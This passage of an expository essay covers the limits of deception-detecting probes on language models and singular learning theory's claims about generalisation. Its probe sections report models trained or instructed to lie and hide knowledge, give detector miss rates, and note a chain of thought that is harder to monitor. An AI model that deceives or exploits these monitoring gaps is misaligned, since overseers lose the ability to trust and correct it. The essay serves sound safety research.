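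Statisticians have developed partial remedies. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to the kinds of calibration case that are more common in use. This restores the guarantee if one knows how much more common each kind has become, which a large unlabelled sample from the new setting may be enough to estimate. For gradual drift, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) uses weights that can favour recent observations, which reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. For shifts that are unknown and could be large, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes only a weaker guarantee, for the average error rate over a long stream of cases.

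These remedies offer little protection against a fraudster, because the company can't estimate how common a new trick will be before anyone uses it.

### Probes that detect lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) developed a linear probe to detect lies by Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent a piece of text at one layer of the network, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results.

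To find the weights, they presented simple factual statements as the model's own replies, each once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of every statement so that the probe would respond to the model's apparent intention rather than the truth of the statement. The probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens, and the threshold is meant to flag 1% of the model's replies to ordinary instructions.

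They reported that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the ordinary replies, although the probe is supposed to score whole replies. With the threshold set on whole replies, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, so the probe missed about 27% of the deceptive replies instead of 4%.

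Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten data sets with different kinds of deception. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 where the instructions explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 in a test that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. A value below 0.5 means honest replies tended to score higher than lies.

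They then trained probes with many other pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The best single probe, selected on held-out examples, raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each data set raised it to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so 0.797 isn't a fair estimate of performance in use. When they trained probes on examples from the same data set as the test, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. The model's internal activity evidently contains enough information to separate these lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect another.

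Cooney and colleagues tested the original design on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, whose instructions led them to lie about trivia. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that the probe does not flag. A probe that never flags anything would score 0.50. The median score was 0.84 and the range was 0.64 to 0.95. The probe tended to do better on more capable models.

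They also trained 13 models to hide something. For example, one type treats the user as a woman when translating into French but denies knowing the user's gender. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 for lies that the corresponding original models were instructed to tell. Their own new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers "did you lie?", reached 0.65 on the trained models.

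A separate language model that read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, scored highest at 0.82. But the test favoured this method, because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies for which the chain of thought showed that the model believed otherwise. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might contribute to an audit alongside other evidence.

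*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four models. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the honest replies in the same data set, so there was no shift between calibration and use. Even so, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies from any model.

They also examined what some detectors respond to. In the hardest part of the benchmark, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question although earlier tests showed it knows. Nearly all the lies there are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply contains such a denial, without looking inside the model, gives an AUROC of 0.916 on Llama. The researchers therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Three of their main detectors, built from honest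 and deceptive role-play, did no better on these replies than random directions in the model's activity. A direction based on whether the model knows an answer separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

Some failures may be easy to correct. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) attributes the weakness of probes on Gemma 3 models largely to narrow training data. After training on more varied writing styles, probes reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. This is encouraging, but it covers only changes of style, and an AUROC doesn't give the error rates at a threshold. A deception probe could still qualify as a diagnostic for one model and one well-defined kind of lie if its developers measured both error rates on fresh examples. The results so far don't support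 applying those rates to other kinds of lie or other models.

### Rare and deliberate faults

Real examples of a rare fault are hard to collect. At 100 bad actions per million, reviewers picking actions at random would need to read about three million to find 300 faults. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports some progress on training a probe from only a few faults. With between one and ten examples of a fault, adding many examples without the fault worked better on average than using equal numbers of both. But measuring the probe's miss rate requires other examples of the fault that weren't used in training. If the probe caught all ten of ten such examples, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

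Researchers therefore stage faults by instructing or training models to misbehave, but a staged lie may have little in common with a lie that a model tells to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough reliably labelled examples of such strategic deception. Many staged cases have a simpler explanation. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may just be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe something false.

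Another explanation is role-play. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the model plays a secret agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told a Gemini model that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

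Smith and colleagues argue that without examples of strategic lies, nobody can test whether detectors built on simple lies will fail on strategic ones. They don't claim that the detectors will fail. They see some promise in studying agents that take actions, because an action can contradict a model's stated beliefs.

Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. Cooney and colleagues checked the labels in a part of Liars' Bench where models answer dangerous questions under pressure. Their automated checker disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If the checker was always right, a perfect detector would seem to miss about a third of the responses labelled as lies.

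They also point out that tests of this kind are circular. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers need other evidence of what it believes, so they can only use lies that at least one method can already detect. The test therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect, and the measured miss rate may be too low.

Error rates also change when developers update or replace the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes usually kept working when developers stored a model's parameters at lower precision, but often deteriorated after further training. Probes for private information deteriorated most.

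A model update may leave a probe's ranking of cases intact but change its false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful requests flagged 1% of harmless ones, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by no more than 0.006 in any test. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless requests cross the threshold.

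Such changes can also affect methods that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT‑6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol.

Shire and Kim could easily restore the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless requests through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. Remeasuring the detection rate also requires labelled harmful requests, which can come from an earlier test because users write them. Lies are harder to reuse because an old transcript records what the previous model said, and the new model may lie in different situations or not at all.

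## What singular learning theory proves, and about which learner

An estimate of the learning coefficient is useful as a warning only if a change in it means something. That meaning comes from theorems about a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the settings of a network's parameters.

### Why neural networks are singular

A simple example is a network with one hidden unit that multiplies its input x by a weight b, applies the S-shaped function tanh, and multiplies the result by a second weight a, so its output is a·tanh(bx). Suppose the correct output is always zero. The network is then right whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other weight is. On a plot of a against b, these settings form a cross centred where both weights are zero, and no amount of data will narrow them down to one point.

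In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) calls a model *regular* for a given source of data if exactly one setting of its parameters minimises the average loss and the loss curves upwards in every direction from that setting. Any other model is *singular*. The one-unit network fails both conditions. Large networks do too, and Watanabe notes that near the settings that training finds, a deep network's loss generally curves in far fewer directions than the network has parameters.

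Some of this freedom depends on what the network has learned. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The graph of a ReLU network with a single input is made of straight pieces. The joint between two neighbouring pieces can move without changing the function if the pieces have the same slope, but not if their slopes differ. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have different amounts of freedom.

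Watanabe concludes that inspecting a model's parameters can't show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because many parameter settings give the same behaviour and so no single parameter has a fixed role.

Singularity also undermines a standard way of comparing models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × (average loss on the data) + (d/2) log n.

The number of examples is n, the number of parameters is d, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, measured in nats. In a regular model, n examples narrow the plausible range of each parameter to a share of its original range roughly proportional to 1/√n. Minus the log of that share is ½ log n plus a constant, and summing over the d parameters gives the penalty.

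The reasoning fails for parameters that the data do not determine. For a language model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens of text, the BIC penalty is about 10.4 nats per token. If the network's loss is 3 nats per token, its total score is about 13.4. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens uses no parameters, so its score is its loss of 10.8 nats. BIC therefore ranks the network below uniform guessing, even though the network predicts far better.

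### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the *excess loss* of a setting w. This is its average loss on the source of the data, minus the lowest average loss that any setting achieves. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings whose excess loss is at most ε. Under a uniform prior, V(ε) is proportional to the volume of those settings. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^L · (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

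The exponent L is the learning coefficient, and c is a constant. The multiplicity m is a whole number that adds a logarithmic factor when it is above 1.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its excess loss is w². The excess loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so L = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so L = 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. Apart from the logarithmic factor, each halving of the excess loss requires L more bits of precision in the parameters, so a setting that is already nearly right takes fewer extra bits to improve when L is lower.

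The contributions of separate parameters to L add up. In an example that Murfet gave Filan, a model has ten parameters, but two have no effect and the excess loss is a sum of eight squares, so L is 8/2 = 4. If all d parameters contribute a square, L is d/2 and the BIC penalty is correct. In a singular model L is lower than d/2, provided the prior isn't zero at the flat settings.

For the one-unit network, the excess loss near the cross behaves like a²b². If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where a²b² is at most ε is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So m is 2 and L is 1/2, whereas the BIC would use a coefficient of 1.

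In harder cases, mathematicians find L by changing coordinates. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees coordinates u₁, u₂ and so on in which the excess loss is, up to a positive factor, a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)···. The change of coordinates stretches volumes, which contributes further powers u₁^(h₁)·u₂^(h₂)···. L is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). For example, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the excess loss w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²). Volumes scale with |u|, so k = 1, h = 1 and L = 1, which equals d/2 as expected. Finding the coordinates can be very difficult. Murfet told Filan that calculating L for one model used to take about one doctoral student. The exact value is known for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. For deeper nonlinear networks there are some upper bounds.

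### The free energy and the expected error

A Bayesian learner gives the whole data set a probability, by averaging over all parameter settings with their prior weights. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower value means a better account of the data. Watanabe proved that its average over possible data sets is

free energy = n × (lowest loss) + L log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

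The term L log n follows from the volume formula. If we ignore sampling noise, the probability of the data under a setting with excess loss K is e^(−nK) times its probability under the best setting. This factor is close to 1 when K is well below 1/n, and close to 0 when K is well above it. Its average over the prior is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−L) up to logarithmic factors. Minus the logarithm of n^(−L) is L log n. Much of the difficulty in the full proof comes from the noise.

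The second formula concerns prediction. To predict the next example, the learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The *Bayesian generalisation error* is the average number of nats by which this prediction falls short of the true probabilities. For a data set of n examples, its expected value is

expected error = (error of the best setting) + L/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

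The two formulas are connected because the learner's expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy when that example arrives, and the slope of L log n is L/n. But the bounded terms could change enough from one example to the next to invalidate this step, so the error formula needs its own proof.

Both theorems assume that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. The parameters must lie in a bounded set that includes its edges. The prior must be smooth, and its support must include a setting with the lowest loss. The average loss must be *analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The difference in loss between two settings must not have too large a variance across examples compared with its mean. If this condition fails, the free energy grows differently. The simple form of the error formula also requires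 ordinary Bayesian updating. If the learner gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does, the formula also includes the *singular fluctuation*, which measures how much the posterior's settings disagree about individual examples.

Neither theorem needs realizability. If no setting reproduces the truth, the expected error tends to that of the best setting instead of zero.

### A switch between two solutions

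The free energy formula also applies separately to each region of the parameter space, using that region's own lowest loss and L. A region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy.

Suppose that region U contains simple but slightly inaccurate settings, with an excess loss of 0.01 and L = 2. Region V contains perfect but more complex settings, with an excess loss of 0 and L = 10. Leaving out the terms they share and the smaller terms gives these free energies:

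| Examples (n) | U: 0.01n + 2 log n | V: 10 log n | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 69.1 | U |
| 5,000 | 67.0 | 85.2 | U |
| 7,100 | 88.7 | 88.7 | about equal |
| 10,000 | 118.4 | 92.1 | V |

At 5,000 examples, the odds are about 75 million to one in favour of U. They become even at about 7,100, and at 10,000 they are about 270 billion to one in favour of V. The odds shift from ten to one for U to ten to one for V over about 520 examples. The posterior here jumps from one kind of solution to another, whereas in a regular model it gradually narrows around a single setting.

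The posterior jumps from U to V later than is best for prediction. The expected error is 0.01 + 2/n in U and 10/n in V, so V predicts better beyond 800 examples. At 5,000 examples the learner's expected error is about 0.0104 nats, roughly five times what V would give. After the jump the error falls quickly, and at 10,000 examples it is about 0.001 nats. Watanabe notes that the region the posterior selects is not, in general, the one that would minimise the error.

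Such a jump could be hard to see from the loss alone. At 7,100 examples, the expected error differs between the regions by about 0.009 nats, a small change for a language model whose total loss is around 3 nats. Watanabe warns that jumps also make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong, because an abrupt change can be a normal part of learning.

The bounded terms can change when the switch happens. If they favour U by a factor of 150, for example because U starts with more prior probability, the switch comes at about 7,650 examples instead. Murfet told Filan that terms of this size were not negligible in one of his group's experiments with small networks. He also said that the theory alone can't establish that transitions occur in real systems, because nobody knows all the smaller terms.

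### A learner that generalises badly

Some enthusiasts presented the formulas as the explanation for why huge neural networks generalise. Joar Skalse, who had worked on that question, disputed this in a post on the forum LessWrong, and the post prompted some of Filan's questions to Murfet. Skalse's example of the puzzle is a network with 500,000 parameters that learns from 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Networks like this can fit even random labels, yet training finds a function that also does well on new images.

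Skalse's counterexample is a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to degree four. One parameter is the coefficient of x⁴. The coefficient of x³ is a product of two parameters, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. Suppose the learner has seen one data point, where x is 1 and the output is 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant 1 is intuitively the simplest. But if the function is x⁴, the other four coefficients are zero, and a product of several parameters can be zero in many ways. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest L and that the learner is biased towards complicated functions, although it meets the theory's assumptions.

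The example needs a repair, because when the inputs vary, Watanabe's rules for sums and products give L = 5/2 whichever of the five functions is the truth. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 whether its target is zero or one. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the advantage of x⁴ comes from the log log n term. The repair is to replace the products with powers of single parameters. If the coefficient of x³ is the square of one parameter, that of x² the cube of another, and so on, then L is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. This learner's expected error falls faster when the truth is complicated than when it is simple, and the theorems still apply to it.

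Murfet replied that L measures how easily a particular model can refine a parameter setting that is nearly right, which depends on how the model's parameters produce its functions. It was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. He then separated the puzzle of how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, when the BIC would penalise it so heavily, from the puzzle of why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise on real data. He thinks the theory comes close to resolving the first, apart from open questions about the limit of large n, the technical conditions, and the relation between Bayesian error and ordinary test error. He agreed that the theory is far from answering the second, which would require facts about neural networks and about natural data.

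Murfet did claim some progress on the second puzzle, because the theory reduces much of it to the question of why neural networks have a low L on natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real step, but he thinks it more promising to study directly which functions a network's parameters tend to produce. Murfet accepted that popular accounts of the theory had misled some readers into thinking the second puzzle was solved. He thought the theory was mainly useful for explaining transitions and the structure that emerges during learning, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

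A comment attributed to Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, contains a different defence of the theory, in reply to Skalse's complaint that it abstracts away from the prior and from how parameters produce functions. The commenter points out that L depends on both, and on the source of the data, and that the odd parametrisation in Skalse's example causes its odd result. The commenter describes L/n as a satisfying answer for Bayesian learning on average, but acknowledges that deep learning researchers usually want to know about finite samples and gradient descent.

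I think that answers the complaint as Skalse worded it, but it leaves his main point standing.

The theorems take L as an input, so finding the value of L/n requires first calculating or measuring L. Nobody can yet calculate L for deep nonlinear networks.

One argument from the discussion partly explains why L might be low. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and the learner has four. The learner can split one unit's contribution between two identical units in any proportion, or set one unit's outgoing weights to zero and let its incoming weights vary. These freedoms lower L, so a Bayesian network should learn more easily from data that a narrower network could have produced. Skalse replied that this explains generalisation in practice only on the assumption that processes in the world resemble small networks.

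### Whether real data sets are large enough

Skalse also objected to the theory's reliance on the limit of unlimited data, because classical learning theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise when data are plentiful, and what remains unexplained is generalisation from small samples. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data the formulas need to become accurate, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small experiments with relatively few examples.

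The theorem holds in the limit, but using L/n before then can underestimate the error, as the example with regions U and V shows. Only V contains perfect settings, so the learning coefficient of the whole model is 10, and L/n at 5,000 examples is 0.002. The learner's expected error at that point is about 0.0104, five times higher, because the posterior is still concentrated on U.

The limit causes a further problem when the loss isn't analytic, as with ReLU units. Smooth functions can closely approximate a ReLU, but Skalse points out that their long-run behaviour may differ. For example, on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the losses x²y² and min(|x|, |y|) are both zero wherever x or y is zero. With x²y², the settings whose loss is below a given tolerance gradually concentrate around the origin as the tolerance shrinks. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, about 55% of them have both coordinates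 within 0.1 of zero. With min(|x|, |y|), the share stays at about 10%. The hope of understanding a network by studying a few highly singular points therefore depends on smoothness as well as on very large samples.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has run experiments with quantities from the theory, makes the finite-data objection more strongly in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the formulas become exact for any fixed network as data accumulate, but says the number of examples needed to guarantee this may, in the worst case, be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. If so, no data set could be large enough for a network with millions of parameters.

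He adds that the flatness has to be exact. If a small imperfection changes the excess loss from w⁴ to w⁴ + 0.001w², L jumps from 1/4 to 1/2 in the limit, however small the added term is. But the new term dominates only when w is within about 0.03 of zero, where the excess loss is below about two millionths. With far fewer than a million examples, the learner behaves almost as if L were still 1/4. So near-flatness can matter in practice even when the theorem, applied strictly, gives the value for a regular model.

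Vaintrob acknowledges that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so he gives two examples where he thinks the theory fails. One is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. An analysis that treats the network's many units statistically predicts the free energy, and its prediction matches experiments. To a first approximation, each unit's weights are drawn independently from a shared distribution. The free energy comes from this randomness across many units, and no single flat point determines it. Hironaka's coordinates would require the leading coefficient to be a rational number, but it is irrational.

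The other example is a learner that approximates a large matrix by a product of two thinner ones. The theory gives a definite answer if some of the matrix's *singular values*, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks they tend to decline smoothly, with no gap between large values and values small enough to treat as zero. If they fall as i^(−0.4), which is within the range Vaintrob reports, the 500th value is about 8% of the first and the 1,000th about 6%. He finds that treating the small values as zero anyway gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

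He leaves out much of the mathematics and says he would be happy to be wrong, so these examples are weaker evidence than a published proof. He also values many of the experiments done under the theory's name. He thinks they measure real statistical properties of networks, but that their success doesn't show that singularities explain those properties.

The same disagreement came up again in a 2026 forum discussion. One commenter, apparently Murfet, wrote that singular learning theory does not explain why gradient descent on very large networks generalises. The theory provides a framework in which large Bayesian models need not generalise poorly, but proving that something is possible doesn't explain why it happens. The commenter also disputed that the theory is only about infinite data, since physicists and statisticians routinely use asymptotic approximations at finite sizes and test them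 by experiment. Another participant guessed that neural networks already favour the right functions at sample sizes where the supposedly minor terms still outweigh L log n. If so, L is the wrong quantity for explaining generalisation, even for a Bayesian learner.

### From Bayesian sampling to gradient descent

Even with unlimited data, the theorems would apply to a different learner from the one companies train. They concern Bayesian prediction, which averages over every setting of the parameters, whereas a company deploys a single network found by SGD. Nobody can compute the Bayesian average for a large network, and probably no single setting reproduces it.

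The *Gibbs generalisation error* is a closer match. It is the expected error of a single setting drawn at random from the posterior, and it depends on both L and the singular fluctuation. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, it is twice the error of the Bayesian average. Applying it to ordinary test error would require showing that the results of many SGD runs resemble draws from the posterior. This is the unproven step that Murfet mentioned to Filan, and Murfet doesn't expect a solution soon.

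Skalse is less worried about this gap than Murfet, because he regards gradient descent as close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021) notes that random parameter settings are strongly biased towards simple functions, which could help explain generalisation if training preserves the bias. A commenter on Skalse's post thought the two processes were very different, because networks that could learn a general rule for modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead. Skalse answered that a Bayesian sampler would also memorise occasionally, so the question is whether SGD does it more often than the posterior predicts.

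Deep linear networks offer some support for the connection. When their initial weights are small, SGD tends to find a crude approximation first and then add one independent pattern at a time. As its data increased, a Bayesian learner would move through solutions in the same order, from low L to high. Murfet said this was based partly on theory and partly on observation, and he called extending it to ordinary networks a big leap.

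He expects the comparison to work better when two solutions are close together and training could go either way. Their losses and learning coefficients then give a testable prediction about which one SGD will find. If the solutions are far apart, the result may depend on the whole path of training from its starting point, and the posterior contains no information about that path.

### Applying the error formula to the email agent

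Suppose the email agent were an exact Bayesian learner with L = 10 that had learned to imitate employees' replies from 10,000 independent messages. Suppose also that it could represent their behaviour perfectly and that the error formula were accurate at that sample size. Its expected error would then be 0.001 nats.

If the employees never leaked a file, an agent that leaks in a fraction p of its replies has an error of at least −log(1 − p), which is almost exactly p when p is small. An error of 0.001 nats is therefore compatible with up to one leak per thousand replies, a thousand times the safety claim's rate of one per million. Lowering the limit to one per million would take ten million messages.

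The expected error is also an average over all the archives the company might have had, but the company has only one. Since the error can't be negative, the chance that it exceeds 0.1 nats, which is 100 times its expected value, is at most 1%. But the chance could be that high, and an error of 0.1 nats means roughly one leak in ten replies. Like the finite-class bound, the calculation doesn't cover a rare message that becomes common in use.

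The free energy and error formulas are theorems about an idealised learner's average performance on data like its training data. They don't bound the behaviour of a deployed network trained with SGD, so they are not guarantees in the sense used here. For such networks they are a description, whose accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

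## What singular learning theory measures in trained networks

An accurate description can still help with safety. Researchers have tested ideas from singular learning theory on trained networks with up to nine billion parameters. They had clear successes in small networks and more mixed results in large ones.

### How to test a description

Suppose the email agent sometimes sends files to strangers, and the engineers think it has learned to obey any message signed by a manager. Their explanation should predict cases they didn't use to form it. If it is right, a stranger who signs as a manager should get the file, and one who signs as a trainee should not. The prediction counts for more if the engineers write it down before the test, because people can adjust almost any explanation to fit results they have already seen.

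The engineers also need to know when the explanation holds. It might hold for messages in English but not in French, or stop holding after the next update.

Changing the supposed cause should change the effect. If the engineers remove managers' signatures from the archive and retrain the agent, it should stop sending files to strangers who sign as managers. Without such a test, they could mistake a coincidence for a cause, especially with measurements made during training, when many quantities change together simply because the network is improving.

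### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They use the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which applies the same definition to the region around one trained network instead of the whole parameter space. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe the usual method, which Lau and colleagues developed:

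1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of data, add random noise to every parameter, and pull the parameters slightly back towards w*.
3. Repeat this many times and record the loss at each setting.
4. Average the recorded losses and subtract the loss at w*.
5. Multiply the difference by n/log n, where n is the number of examples.

The noisy steps are called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). In theory, they visit settings near w* roughly in proportion to their probability under a Bayesian posterior that gives the data less weight than usual. Apart from the pull towards w*, a setting with excess loss K has a weight proportional to e^(−tK), where t is the multiplier in the last step. Researchers can use a value of t other than n/log n if they use the same value in the sampling and the final multiplication.

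Two losses from the previous section show why this works. If a model has one parameter and its excess loss is w², the average excess loss of the samples is 1/(2t). Multiplying by t gives 1/2, the correct learning coefficient. If the excess loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4t), which gives 1/4. The samples spread further from the minimum when the loss is flatter, but their average excess loss is lower.

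With a million examples, the multiplier n/log n is about 72,400. If the samples' loss averages 0.0005 nats above the trained network's, the estimate is about 36. An error of 0.0001 nats in that average changes the estimate by about 7. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the samples may drift to settings with a lower loss than the trained network's. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

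### Why the estimates are unreliable

The samples may not come from the intended posterior. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) acknowledges that SGLD with a fixed step size has a bias that doesn't vanish however long it runs. The usual convergence proofs also rely on assumptions that singular models probably violate. *Structural Inference* (2025), which applied related methods to a small language model, calls sampling quality its main limitation.

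In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked how far SGLD samples move from the trained weights in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Such samples provide little information about the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, it overwhelmed the effect of the loss, so the samples reflected only the pull.

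Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random changes to the parameters and kept only those that left the predictions almost unchanged. But there was still no single value to report. If the loss is shaped like a bowl around the trained network, the estimate is

½ × the sum, over all directions, of sμ / (1 + sμ).

Here μ is the curvature of the loss in a direction, and s combines the multiplier t with how far the samples may move. At s = 10,000, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.495, close to the maximum of 0.5, while one with a curvature of 0.000001 adds only 0.005. The estimate therefore roughly counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a cut-off set by s.

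In Pythia-1B, raising s from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raised the count about sixteenfold. The count would level off as s grew if steep directions were clearly separate from flat ones, but the curvatures decline with no gap. The same problem arises in Vaintrob's example of a matrix whose singular values decline smoothly. LLC estimates are therefore most useful when compared with others made using the same settings.

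### Experiments that change the training data

The first tests used very small networks. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Chen and colleagues verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models in 2023. They studied a toy model of superposition, a network that represents more features than it has internal dimensions.

Later work studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which these networks first learned which token tends to follow another, then longer phrases, then patterns such as nested brackets. Changes in the LLC coincided with some of these stages. This is evidence that the estimates respond to something real, but the correlation doesn't show what causes the stages.

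Wang and Murfet used *susceptibilities*, which measure, without retraining, how an average over nearby parameter settings would respond if one kind of training example became slightly more common. Suppose that the sampled settings with a high loss on repeated phrases also tend to have a high loss on rare names. Giving repeated phrases more weight makes those settings less probable, so the expected loss on rare names falls too. The size of the response depends on the covariance between the two losses.

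Wang and Murfet's first experiment concerned the *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads (parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) that lets a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier. The model had two layers, 16 heads and three million parameters. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely connected with the circuit, many of which were in second appearances of rare terms. They then trained new models with these tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the normal amount, using four models at each weight.

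Without the tokens, the circuit hardly formed. Doubling or quadrupling the tokens' weight made it form earlier, and models trained with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while those with normal weight usually had one. The method had therefore correctly identified data that help produce the circuit.

The second experiment is closer to a safety problem. The models had to say whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, and the training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of bracket. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

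From susceptibilities in 30 trained models, Wang and Murfet predicted that adding strings that were almost correctly nested would raise the LLC of the nesting rule but not of the counting rule. They expected this to favour counting, because the free energy formula favours a lower learning coefficient when the losses are equal. They measured the LLCs of 15 models on the new data, and the prediction was right. They also designed a second set of strings to raise the LLC of the counting rule, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

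| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| With strings that have almost equal counts | 0.497 |

All 100 models in the second row learned to count. The result in the third row was also in the predicted direction, but for the wrong reason. The LLC of the counting rule should have risen. Instead, both rules' LLCs fell, and the nesting rule's fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes very small changes.

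The results are impressive because both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the new data didn't simply show the models which rule to follow. But changing the data altered both the LLCs and the models' behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence that susceptibilities can identify influential data than that the LLC determines which rule a network learns.

### A comparison with a known circuit

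To check whether these measurements reflect what a large network is doing, researchers need an independent account of how it works. Ji and colleagues produced one for Pythia-1B on a task where the model predicts the next closing bracket. They disabled parts of the network, measured how its predictions changed, and used these results with other tests to identify a circuit of 26 components out of 144. Removing the part of the circuit's signals that records which brackets are open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at around 60%.

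They then estimated the LLC of every component and compared it with the effect of disabling that component. In the finished model, the rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the circuit, it fell to 0.16. So the agreement may not extend far beyond the artificial task.

Ji and colleagues also followed the components through 154 copies of the model saved during training. Changes in a component's total curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the team replaced each component's importance with the median for the whole model, so most of the association came from a trend the components shared.

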